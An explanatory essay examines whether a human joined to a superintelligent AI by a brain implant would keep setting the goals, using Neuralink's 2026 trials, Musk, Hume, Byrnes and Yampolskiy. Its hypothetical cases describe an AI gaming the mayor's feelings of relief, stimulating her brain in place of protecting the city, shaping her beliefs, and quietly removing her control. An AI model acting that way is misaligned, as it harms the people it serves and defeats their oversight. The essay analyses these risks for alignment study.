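# Who does the thinking when a human is linked to a superintelligent AI

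## The proposal to link human brains to AI, and the question it raises

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. According to Harvard Medicine (2024), Jacques Vidal, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term in 1973. He proposed that the brain's electrical signals might one day control prosthetic devices. Most of the work since then has also been medical. Some people with paralysis have used these devices to steer a computer cursor, and others have used them to move a robotic arm, according to Bloomberg's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2026).

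A few technology founders want to join healthy human brains to AI so closely that the two act as one. Elon Musk wants this largely because he fears superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all thinking tasks, including those that confer power, such as engineering, strategy and persuasion. The worry is that people might build one before solving the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of the people it works for, could do great harm without hating anyone. Humans have wiped out many animals that were merely in the way of a road or a field, and a misaligned superintelligence might treat humans in roughly the same way.

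The proposal is to make the AI part of us before it can become a rival. A linked system is a human and an AI that are joined by a brain-computer interface and act together. In its full form, such a system needs write access, meaning that the device can change brain activity as well as read it. Without write access, the interface would only be an input device, and the AI's answers would still have to reach the person through a screen or a loudspeaker.

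### The bandwidth argument

Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. The next year he explained his reasons at length to the blogger Tim Urban, who published them in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Everything in the explanation turns on bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second, measured in bits. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

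1. AI will greatly surpass human intelligence, and nobody is going to stop people from building it.
2. Humans pass information to machines very slowly. Musk's example is a person typing on a phone with two thumbs.
3. If the channel is too slow, the AI will not wait for the human. It will go ahead alone.
4. The more separate the AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them.
5. A fast enough channel would bind the AI to the person so tightly that it would no longer be something separate.
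6. So people should build fast brain interfaces, and should have them working before superintelligence gets far along.

Musk expects the AI to become another layer of the person's own mind, so someone whose AI solved a problem would feel that she had solved it herself. Urban reports that this idea made sense to him one evening, but by the next day the AI again seemed like something he would be talking to.

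Musk's second argument concerns power among people. If everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, billions of human-AI pairs would decide the future together, and no single owner of a superintelligence could dominate the rest. This is a reason to spread AI widely, but wide access helps only if each AI does what its own human wants, so the argument depends on the one about bandwidth.

The argument combines a claim about communication speed with a claim about goals. Thumbs are a slow channel for communication, and engineers can measure that speed and perhaps improve it. Musk also claims that a separate AI is more likely to turn against people than one closely joined to them. He offers little support for this beyond asking rhetorically how anyone could make sure that separate, far cleverer AIs had goals compatible with human interests. The question is fair, but closeness does not obviously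 answer it. A tapeworm is joined to its host about as closely as one creature can be to another, and this does not make it adopt the host's interests.

Urban raised a different doubt, pointing out that even with an interface to the whole brain, a computer would still think enormously faster than a person. Musk granted this, replying that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in any other direction. His concession is larger than it may seem, because a faster channel would let the human and the AI exchange thoughts more quickly without making the human think any faster.

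### The objection, and a mayor with eight plans

The standard objection is based on that difference. In a linked system, the AI would do nearly all the thinking that matters, and the human would be a slow component with little effect on the result. The pair's actions would therefore depend on the AI's goals, and the alignment problem would remain.

Consequential cognition is the thinking that determines what a system does in the world: forming plans, predicting their results, and choosing between them. Daydreaming and enjoying a plan that somebody else drew up fall outside it, because they change nothing in the world. The definition does not settle the dispute, because it covers choosing between plans as well as drawing them up. A human who did almost none of the planning might still make the choice, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much that choice is worth.

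A hypothetical mayor of a low-lying city at the mouth of a river wants to protect it from floods. She is linked to a superintelligent AI, and the link is as fast as any engineer could want, with write access. The AI makes millions of intermediate decisions. It decides which rainfall records to trust and how much sea-level rise to expect. It weighs the value of a street of old houses against that of a stretch of marsh, and guesses what the city council would vote for. It designs and simulates thousands of barriers, pumps and drainage channels, and rejects nearly all of them. It then offers her eight plans. One might rely on a tidal barrier, and another on buying out the lowest districts and letting them flood. She considers the eight and picks one, and the city carries it out.

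Musk's supporters would naturally say that the mayor protected the city. The wish and the final choice were hers, and since the AI was by then a part of her, the work in between was hers too, much as a person's unconscious processing of a sentence is that person's own. The objector would say that the AI protected the city after the mayor asked it to, and that she signed off at the end. Both descriptions get the events right, so retelling the story more carefully will not settle the disagreement.

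The mayor never sees the plans the AI discarded, or most of the judgements behind the eight she does see. The story also leaves open whether the AI is misaligned. Its goals may match hers exactly, or they may differ slightly and it may have found eight plans that serve both. The two situations could look the same to her. Feeling that the plans are her own thoughts would not help her tell which was true, and might well make her less inclined to try.

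### Where the technology stands at the end of 2026

The device closest to Musk's proposal is Neuralink's implant, Telepathy, which for now is a medical aid. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes how a surgical robot inserts 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes record nerve cell activity while the participant attempts or imagines a movement, and software translates the recording into commands for a computer. Signals travel only from the brain to the computer, so the participant learns how the computer responds by looking and listening, as anyone else would.

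*Neuralink* (2026), a dossier that the enthusiasts' site Tesla Mag compiled from the company's own publications, describes how patients use the implant. A new participant moves the cursor by trying to move a hand. After some minutes, the person stops thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want it. Several participants have matched the rate at which an able-bodied person conveys information with a mouse, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One man has fed himself with a robotic arm. A medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. The company supplied these figures and chose these cases, and it also says that the device has caused no serious adverse events. But threads in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, did pull back out of place, and Neuralink changed its methods afterwards.

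A newer trial, VOICE, aims to restore speech. NDTV Profit's *Heartfelt Breakthrough* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Neuralink showed a man who cannot speak telling his partner that he loved her, in an artificial voice that software produced from his brain signals. One participant reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with errors in 5.8% of the output, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), which cautions that this is an early result from one person. Ordinary English conversation is roughly twice as fast. Musk nonetheless wrote on 30 October 2026 that output would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes this promise and warns that the prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification.

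Neuralink announced 21 participants in January 2026. By November it reported more than 30 and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support a request to sell a device. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has allowed the trial but has not approved the implant. The company has not said how many people will take part or for how long.

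All this is somewhat behind the forecast Musk gave Urban in 2017, when he thought that people without a disability could be using the technology in 8 to 10 years, between 2025 and 2027. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take 50. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said Musk's forecast would not come true, because he had not explained how to get from the crude recording methods then in use to the device he described. With a year left in the period Musk gave, the implants are still experimental, and the trials enrol people with paralysis or severe speech impairment.

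One recent test comes closer to the mayor's situation than the rest. In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a VOICE participant, trying out new features with him. In one of them, he thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, carries out the task on the computer by itself. Only one person has tried the prototype, and Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on its speed, accuracy or reliability. According to Tesla Mag's report on the session, Neuralink presents the feature as a first illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow. That description is slightly odd, because the agent does not make the man's words leave his brain any faster. He gets more done because the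 AI does more work for each word he sends. This is the division of labour that the objector expects to find in a linked system, in a small and entirely benign form.

Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. The company, whose co-founders include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from investors, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). OpenAI was apparently the largest investor, though this claim comes from an unnamed TechCrunch source, as relayed in AI News' *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain Computer Interfaces*. OpenAI's own announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), confirms that it took part but gives no amount.

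Merge Labs says on its hiring page that its long-term mission is to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence", and that it will connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes. In its launch statement, reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, the company adds that it would send signals in and out by methods such as ultrasound, which reaches deep into the body, and that it aims to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. It estimates that bandwidth and brain coverage must both increase by several orders of magnitude, and its founders expect the work to take decades.

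In its announcement, OpenAI also says it expects fast interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with limited and noisy signals. This is sensible engineering, since brain recordings are noisy and someone or something has to work out what the person meant. But it would place an AI inside the channel as well as at the far end. An AI would therefore have interpreted the mayor's wish for flood protection before any planning began.

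The AI in such a pair is much further developed than the link. Given a short instruction, an agent like the one in the Grok test can take over a computer's operating system and work through the steps without further help. But the agent is not a superintelligence, and the man who uses it communicates with it more slowly than a healthy person speaks, so nobody has yet built a linked system like the mayor's.

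## The case that the human would set the goals

A defender of linked systems can accept the objection that the human would do little of the thinking, but argue that this doesn't matter because thinking and setting the goals are different jobs. A woman who takes a taxi across a strange city does none of the navigating, but she still ends up at the address she gave the driver. If a linked system worked the same way, the human could do almost none of the thinking and still determine what it was for.

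### Musk's comparison with the brain

Musk agrees with the objector that the AI would do most of the thinking. In 2019 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Elon Musk*, that "the vast majority of our intelligence will be digital". He does not think this would put the digital part in charge, because he believes every human brain already has the same kind of arrangement between its limbic system and its cortex. The limbic system is a group of structures deep in the brain that people usually associate with emotion and with drives such as hunger and fear. The cortex is the folded outer layer that does most of the planning and reasoning. Musk says that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", meaning that the limbic system controls the cortex even though the cortex is far cleverer.

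Musk describes the limbic system as if it were a person who gets hungry, tired, angry or lustful and tells the cortex to deal with it, with no idea what the cortex is doing. In literal terms, signals from one part of the brain make some results feel better than others, and another part works out how to get them. Musk's favourite example is sex. People have put an enormous amount of thought into having sex without having children. He finds this slightly absurd and says they do it because it makes the limbic system happy.

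A superintelligent AI would be a third layer on top of these two. Musk takes some comfort from how well the existing layers work together, and says he has never met anyone who wanted to delete either one. If a cortex can coexist with a much less intelligent limbic system, perhaps a superintelligence can coexist with both. This inference rests on a single case, and Musk did not argue for it strongly. When Fridman asked him whether he hoped Neuralink would let people merge with AI, Musk put the chance at "above zero percent".

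In a 2024 conversation that Fridman published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk suggested that a superintelligence might have a use for humans as "a source of will", or purpose. The impulse would start in the limbic system, pass through the cortex and go on to the AI, which in a benign future might simply be trying to make the limbic system happy. Musk regards phones and laptops as a crude version of this third layer that people already have, and points to the computing power that goes into dating apps.

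In 2017 Musk wanted a fast channel so that the AI would not leave the human behind. In 2024 he repeated that worry but added a second reason, which was to help the AI find out what people want. He said that to a computer, a person with a keyboard is much like a house plant, which is hard to make happy, even for someone who sincerely wants to, because it communicates so little. He thinks that implants could raise human output by a factor of a thousand to a million, and that this would make it easier to align AI with "collective human will". OpenAI gave a similar reason for investing in Merge Labs, saying that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to "express intent".

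The new argument is better than the old one because it does not require the human to keep up with the AI's thinking. The mayor would only have to convey, in enough detail, what sort of city she wanted, without following the simulation of a thousand tidal barriers. A taxi driver needs only an address because he already knows that his passenger wants a direct and safe route. The mayor's wish leaves much more unspoken, including how she feels about old houses, marsh birds, debt and the people in the low-lying streets. A fast channel might carry more of this than speech could.

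A faster channel might also carry a lot of rubbish. Musk himself observed that a slow channel forces people to work out what matters most before they speak, and he expects faster channels to make everyone more verbose. A mayor who could send a million times as much information might send mostly passing worries.

### Hume's slave and its limits

The idea that goals come from somewhere other than intelligence is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning can show a walker that the bridge ahead has collapsed, but this matters to the walker only if he wants to cross or would mind falling in. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", Hume wrote, and by passions he meant desires and aversions as well as strong emotions. He added that someone who preferred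 the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger would not be contradicting reason.

If Hume is right, becoming better at reasoning does not by itself give a person new goals. The mayor's AI could know everything about rivers, but that knowledge would be a reason to build a barrier only if somebody disliked floods. The mayor's contribution would be small, but without it the system would have no reason to act.

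A medical case that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Brain damage had left a man without any emotions. He was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to what machine-learning researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong before the game ends, and emotions may give people similar feedback in ordinary life. He also thinks that emotions are fairly simple, and that their simplicity lets them work in a world very unlike the one in which they evolved. Sutskever was recalling something he had once read, and one patient is weak evidence, but the case does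 show a good intellect failing at everyday decisions without the simple emotions that normally guide them.

Hume's argument also creates problems for this case. If intelligence brings no goals with it, a superintelligence could have any goals, and its intelligence would not correct them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it is one of the main reasons people worry about misaligned AI. Hume's "slave" is reason, a faculty with no wants of its own. But an AI that makes plans and carries them out has more than reason, because its training has left it with tendencies to bring about some results and avoid others. Those tendencies function as passions whether or not the AI feels anything. A linked system might therefore contain two sets of passions, and nothing in Hume implies that the human's would prevail.

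Hume also thought that reason affects the passions. He wrote that he may long for a fruit because he believes it is delicious, but the longing stops as soon as someone convinces him that he was wrong. Whoever supplies a person's beliefs therefore has much influence over her desires, and in the linked system the AI nearly always supplies them. If the AI tells the mayor that the marsh will be dead in ten years whatever she does, she may stop wanting to save it, even though the AI has not argued with her values.

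It is also hard to say which goals come from the limbic system. When Fridman objected that people want power as well as food and sex, Musk replied that power was "limbic too, I think", but he then granted that some goals are "fairly cerebral", such as his own wish to understand the universe. Later in the conversation he said he requires his engineers to delete so many parts and steps that they have to put at least a tenth of them back. They hate this because they vividly remember the one deletion that caused trouble. Musk calls the rule "a cortical override to a limbic instinct", so in this case the smarter part of the brain controls the dumber one.

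Hume thought that when reason seems to defeat a passion, a calm passion has usually defeated a violent one. On this view, Musk's engineers overcome their fear of deleting things because they also want a good rocket. This may well be true, but it weakens Musk's argument. If every winning motive counts as limbic, then the limbic system controls the cortex by definition, and the brain is no longer evidence that a simple part can govern a clever one.

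### Whether the AI's thinking would be the human's own

Another argument draws on Musk's idea that the AI would become a layer of the person's own mind rather than a servant. There would then be nobody else in the system to have rival goals. Wait But Why illustrates the idea by pointing out that people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". If the mayor's AI disagreed with her about a barrier, she would experience the disagreement as her own indecision.

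Urban and Naam also described how knowledge from the cloud might feel as interfaces improved. At first a person would ask a question in her head and see the answer there as text. With a better interface she would know the answer a second later, as if she had remembered it. Later still she would know it at once and be unable to tell whether it came from the cloud or her own memory. Finally she might understand *Moby Dick* well enough to have opinions about its themes without having read it. Naam thought all of this was eventually possible, though the last stage would take a very long time, if it ever came.

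All four stages concern knowledge, and they leave open whose goals the AI would have, however much it felt like part of oneself. The later stages worsen the problem in Hume's fruit example, because a mayor who cannot tell her own memories from the AI's contributions has no particular reason to double-check the claim about the marsh.

Musk told Urban that if AI were linked to the will of a great many people, the outcome would be one they wanted, "because it would be a function of their will". But in mathematics, a function is any rule that turns an input into an output. If *w* stands for what a person wants, then 2*w* and −*w* are both functions of her will, even though −*w* is the opposite of what she wants. The link could guarantee that her wishes reach the AI, but the outcome would depend on what the AI does with them.

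In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman reaches a similar hope by a different argument. He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so merging is probably the best outcome for humans. He would like everyone to be on "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. The merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or people might instead become very close friends with a chatbot. The friendship needs no implant, so in that case the caring must be what prevents the conflict. Alignment researchers are trying to build roughly that, an AI that cares about people, and Altman does not say how an electrode would help to produce one.

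Altman's essay also contains an observation that fits badly with Musk's example of dating apps. Altman believes that the merge has already begun, and his evidence is that "our phones control us". He writes that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that he was badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. The algorithms pursue targets set by their creators, using methods that no human could have worked out. Musk describes the phone as a machine that helps people satisfy their limbic impulses, whereas Altman describes algorithms that detect what triggers those impulses and use it to serve a company's goals. Both descriptions are probably accurate, sometimes of the same app. The user's impulses power all this activity but do not determine its goals.

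The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil takes the idea of ownership furthest. In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), he predicted that the non-biological part of human intelligence would be a billion times greater than the biological part. If the whole were a brain with 86 billion nerve cells, the biological part would be about 86 of them. Kurzweil nonetheless had no doubt that "I will be smarter in 2851", when he would be about 900 years old. He still holds this general view. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that he has become an adviser to Subsense, which hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and is still experimenting on mice. At the announcement, Kurzweil said the point of humans is to "expand who we are".

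The natural argument for Kurzweil's "I" is gradual growth. An adult knows vastly more than she did as a baby, yet we consider her the same person. A defender may ask why a mind couldn't also grow beyond the brain and remain the same mind. That is a fair question about identity, but people who change gradually can remain the same people and still end up wanting things that would have horrified them at the start. Even if Kurzweil is right that the being of 2851 will be Kurzweil, that gives him very little basis today for predicting what it will be trying to do.

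### What neuroscience leaves of the comparison

The defence depends on the brain as its example, so it matters whether Musk has described the brain correctly. His layers come from the "triune brain", a theory that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s and the astronomer Carl Sagan later made famous. On this theory, evolution stacked three brains, first a reptile's for survival, then a mammal's limbic system for emotion, and finally a neocortex for thought. Urban describes the same sequence as three bosses arriving one after another in a crowded cockpit.

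Neurobiologists gave up the theory long ago. The psychologists Joseph Cesario and David Johnson and the biologist Heather Eisthen set out the case against it for their colleagues in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). All vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, including a counterpart of the cortex. Evolution enlarged and reorganised these regions differently in different lineages, rather than adding new parts on top of old ones. Cesario and his colleagues also think the layered picture has harmed psychology by encouraging researchers to see human choices as struggles between an animal impulse and a rational overseer.

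So Musk's image of a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it has to go, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Which part of a system supplies the goals depends on how the parts work together, not on how old they are, just as a thermostat controls a boiler whichever was installed first.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, keeps the division of labour but drops the evolutionary story. In his account, the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the volume and includes the cortex. It starts with no knowledge, so its early outputs are more or less random. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify most of how it works. When something good by its innate standards happens, such as getting food when hungry, it sends a reward signal to the learning part, which adjusts its connections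 to make whatever led to the reward more likely. After years of this, a person has learned to do things that the steering part could never represent, such as applying for a mortgage.

Byrnes uses this to explain why a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a human learns to seek status. The two may have broadly similar learning machinery, but their steering parts reward different things. Similarly, one machine-learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on what its programmers reward. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a researcher who proposed a related idea in 2016 calls this account a remarkable synthesis. It is still a hypothesis about the brain, which nobody understands very well.

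Byrnes divides the brain differently from Musk. Anatomists usually count the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the hippocampus as limbic, but Byrnes assigns the hypothalamus to the steering part and the other two to the learning part. Once the labels are corrected, his account supports much of Musk's argument, because in Byrnes's account a small and fairly simple part of the brain shapes the aims of a much larger and cleverer one.

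In Byrnes's account, however, the steering part of the brain influences the cortex mostly by training it, with signals that have shaped it since before birth. The steering part could not check the cortex's plans even in principle, because it has no access to the concepts in them. In Musk's account, by contrast, the limbic system makes demands and the cortex carries them out. A brain implant that lets a person send requests to an already trained AI would create a very different relationship from the one Byrnes describes, which weakens the comparison.

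### What a separately trained AI would lack

The mayor's AI would come to her with its character already formed. A company would have trained it on text by millions of strangers, and then on tasks that the company's staff or software graded. The mayor's relief, disgust and civic pride would have played no part in that training. Once she connected to the AI, it would receive her wishes through the link much as an experienced employee receives a new employer's instructions. It might carry them out faithfully, but the credit for that would belong to whoever trained it.

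In his story about the plant, Musk assumes that the person looking at it already wants to make it happy. Byrnes points out that some sociopaths understand ethics well enough to pass an exam on it but are not moved by it. An AI could likewise know the mayor's wishes in detail without having any tendency to fulfil them, and more bandwidth would improve only its knowledge. Byrnes thinks that programmers will have to choose the rewards of any AI that learns as the brain does, and that nobody yet knows how to write rewards that make an AI want what its supervisor wants.

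The cortex also shares a body with the rest of the brain, so it cannot prosper while the animal dies. If it makes bad decisions about food, it starves too. This does not guarantee good decisions, since people smoke even though it damages their lungs. The AI, however, would run in a data centre, possibly on high ground several hundred kilometres away. If the barrier failed, the mayor could drown and the AI would still have electricity.

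Finally, the cortex depends on the steering part for its rewards throughout life, and it has only clumsy ways of tampering with them, such as drink and drugs. The mayor's AI would not depend on her in this way, since its developer could retrain it next week on signals that have nothing to do with her. And if the link had write access, the AI could tamper with the rewards in her brain. Musk told Fridman that emotions are electrical signals and that a device which triggered the right neurons could do "pretty much anything". In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever over and over to send current into certain parts of their own brains. An AI whose only aim was to make the mayor's limbic system happy could stimulate it directly instead of building a flood barrier, leaving her content even if the city flooded.

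### Sex without procreation

Musk's favourite example contains the same difficulty in a milder form. The sex drive evolved over hundreds of millions of years because animals that had it left more offspring. For nearly all of that time, satisfying the drive was likely to lead to reproduction. Once the human cortex had become capable enough, people invented contraceptives, which let them keep the pleasure of sex and have only as many children as they wanted, often none.

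The drive rewards certain results, and the cortex has been very good at delivering them. Musk sees this in the example, and he is right. But natural selection shaped the drive, and natural selection favours offspring. It has no purposes. Still, if one thinks of reproduction as what the arrangement was for, the arrangement stopped working once the cortex became clever enough. Hunger has a similar history. Sutskever mentioned to Patel that it no longer guides people well now that food is plentiful.

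Musk assumes that the human in a linked system would be in the position of the drive, but the human might equally be in the position of natural selection. Suppose the AI learns from the mayor's feelings through the link. She wants a city that does not flood, but the AI receives her relief when she looks at a plan. While the AI is only moderately clever, the easiest way to cause relief is to produce a safe plan, so she gets both relief and safety. As it becomes better at predicting her, it may find plans that reassure her more but protect her less. A long record of good plans would be poor evidence that this could never happen, because sex and reproduction were also closely linked for a very long time before contraception.

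The defender can reasonably reply that people who use contraception don't feel betrayed by their cortex. They got what they wanted, and their goals are the ones that count. The mayor also has an advantage over natural selection, because she can look at the river, notice that something has gone wrong, and complain. But this helps only if she can see the problem while there is still time to do something about it, and the first clear sign of a problem with a flood barrier may be a flood.

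### An AI that grew up with its human

The brain comparison does show that a cleverer part can spend a lifetime working towards goals that a simpler part helped to set. So even if the AI does nearly all the thinking, it doesn't follow that the AI sets the goals. The objector also has to address how the AI came to have its goals.

A defender can use the same point to improve the proposal. If training ties the cortex to the steering part, perhaps the AI should learn from its human's signals from the beginning. The interface would pick up her reactions as they happened, and the AI would adjust to them for years, as the cortex does. Musk told Fridman in 2019 that the brain is not very adaptable, so the machine will have to do most of the adapting. He was talking about decoding neural signals, but a defender could extend the principle to goals.

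There are two large obstacles, and the first is reaching the right part of the brain. Neuralink's threads record from the motor cortex, near the surface, but Byrnes's steering structures lie much deeper. Merge Labs hopes to reach much more of the brain but, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, considers itself at an early stage. The second obstacle is that even if a device reached those structures, a person would not react often enough to provide most of the AI's training. Someone who had a distinct reaction every ten seconds, sixteen hours a day, would produce about two million in a year. Developers train today's large models on trillions of words. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, as Sutskever explains it, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single grade. The AI would therefore have to learn most of what it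 knows from other people's data, and it would bring any tendencies it picked up there into the partnership.

Sutskever also notes that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data used to train a model, yet understands what she knows more deeply. If researchers could make an AI learn from so little data, one person might be able to train one. The problem from Musk's example would remain, since an AI that learns from a person's reactions may end up pursuing the reactions themselves. A cautious defender would want the person to be able to correct the AI along the way, and might add something like the proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, that humans should make decisions at each step. In this version of the plan, the implant's main use is to collect training data. It would have to be in place before anyone trained the superintelligence,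 and a person who received an implant afterwards would be linked to an AI trained on somebody else's reactions.

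## The case that the AI would be in charge

The objection to linked systems starts from an AI that learned its goals from other people's data. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a linked system, the AI would do nearly all the planning.
2. Whoever does the planning determines what happens.
3. The AI's planning serves the goals that its training gave it.
4. So the linked system would pursue the goals that the AI's training gave it.

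Musk grants the first premise, and a partner far better than any human at planning would very likely end up doing most of it. But that depends partly on how engineers build the system. The pseudonymous LessWrong author niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), describes a way to avoid it. Engineers would find the part of an AI most likely to produce misaligned plans, perhaps the part that plans for the long term, and have people with implants do that work instead. The mayor, for example, would decide that the city should retreat from its lowest districts over thirty years, and the AI would schedule the demolition crews. This would put her in charge, but she would have to do without the AI's thirty-year forecasts of the river, which are what she wanted a superintelligence for.

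The second premise is more doubtful, because a planner, like the taxi driver, can serve somebody else's goal. Before the mayor had an implant, a city engineer chose the height of the walls and the grade of the concrete. If he was honest and understood her goal, the walls protected the streets she wanted to protect.

The engineer lives in the city, can lose his job, and would be ashamed if the wall fell down. An objector may say that this makes him a special case. These facts are reasons to think that his goals fit the mayor's, so the argument depends on the third premise, which concerns the planner's goals.

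As worded, that premise is almost trivially true. Even an AI that did whatever the mayor told it would do so because its training had made it obedient. The conclusion is a problem for her only if training gave the AI goals that differ from hers, so the objector has to show that this is likely.

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes two researchers, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who hope that the AI would not be in charge. They concede that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but point out that humans design the system and so "get to decide the AGI's goals". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of thinking tasks.) If its goal is to help people achieve theirs, they argue, more intelligence only makes it more helpful.

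Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would dispute that designers "decide" an AI's goals. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he describes current AI systems as "grown not crafted". Developers choose the data and the grading method, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the grades improve. Nobody writes a goal into the result or can yet reliably read one out of it. Everitt and Hutter are right that designers influence an AI's goals in a way that no employer influences an employee's. But Soares argues that designers do this without being able to see what goals they are producing, which seems correct for present methods.

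Yampolskiy also cites a formal definition, by the alignment researcher G Gordon Worley, of what the objector denies. Let *U_H*(*x*) be how highly a human rates an option *x*, and *U_A*(*x*) how highly an AI rates it. The AI is aligned with the human over a set of options *X* if, for every *x* and *y* in *X*,

*U_H*(*x*) ≤ *U_H*(*y*) implies *U_A*(*x*) ≤ *U_A*(*y*).

This means that whenever she likes *y* at least as much as *x*, the AI does too. An AI that was indifferent between all options would also pass this test, though Worley presumably didn't intend that. The definition is relative to a set of options, so the mayor's AI might agree with her perfectly about the eight plans she sees and disagree about the thousands it discarded.

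### Yampolskiy's bottleneck

Yampolskiy does not think the mayor would remain even a chooser for long. He distinguishes several kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the passenger tells the car to stop and it stops at once, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, the car responds to the same request by pulling over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, the software infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger says nothing, and the car stops at a gym because a workout would do him good. With each change, the software's judgement replaces more of the passenger's.

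Combining the human and the AI in a cyborg is supposed to avoid this. Yampolskiy agrees that it might help at first, when the AI is good at only a few things. But AI keeps improving while the brain does not, so the human becomes "nothing but a bottleneck" in the combined system. Eventually the human loses control, "either explicitly or at least implicitly", because the brain has nothing of value to offer.

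In explicit removal, somebody or something switches off the link. In implicit removal, the mayor might keep her implant, her title and her eight plans, while the AI predicted her choices so well that the contractors started work before she had answered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 risk analysis, suggests that delegation threatens human influence once people can no longer contest or replace the system they delegated to. By that test, the mayor's influence would be at risk if all eight plans needed the AI to operate the floodgates, because she could choose freely among them but could not do without the AI afterwards.

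In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) gave a more abstract reason to think that the human has nothing to offer. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans are not general in this sense. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million or so fibres in a scrambled but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but the child would never learn to see properly, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Some machine-learning systems do not rely on this arrangement, so the scrambling would not affect their learning.

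If *H* is the set of things humans can learn and *G* is the set of things an AGI can learn, then *G* contains *H*, and

*H* ∪ *G* = *G*.

Putting the two together yields nothing that the AGI lacked. Yampolskiy concludes that "adding HLAI to AGI adds nothing to AGI", where HLAI means human-level AI, and that in a cyborg the human is therefore useless. (Musk, as the paper's acknowledgements record, helped to fund Yampolskiy's safety research.)

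The equation is fine, but it adds up abilities, and what a person wants is not an ability. The mayor's feelings about the marsh do not help anyone predict a flood. An AGI could learn about those feelings, but she is the source of the facts it would be learning. Whether she has anything "of value" to offer depends on the system's goal. She only slows it down if the goal is the best flood defence by some fixed engineering standard, but if the goal is a city she would want to live in, the choice of plan depends on what she wants. So the bottleneck argument shows that she would be useless as a planner, but without the third premise it does not show that the system could do without her.

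It also needs the human brain to stay as it is. In a footnote, Yampolskiy allows that genetic enhancement or uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, might change that, but he thinks the result would be a different species replacing humanity. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) looks for a way to keep up. Its model gives an unaided human a capability Φ_H, adds a gain ΔΦ′ from a brain-machine interface, and lets the AI's capability, Φ_AI(*t*), grow exponentially. After a certain time *t*₂,

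Φ_AI(*t*) > Φ_H + ΔΦ′,

and the interface can no longer keep the human competitive. The proposed remedy is to add brain tissue grown in a laboratory, alone or together with an interface, which gives a larger gain. But a larger gain also runs out if it has any ceiling and the AI's growth has none. The extra tissue buys time, and on the model's own assumptions this is all it can do.

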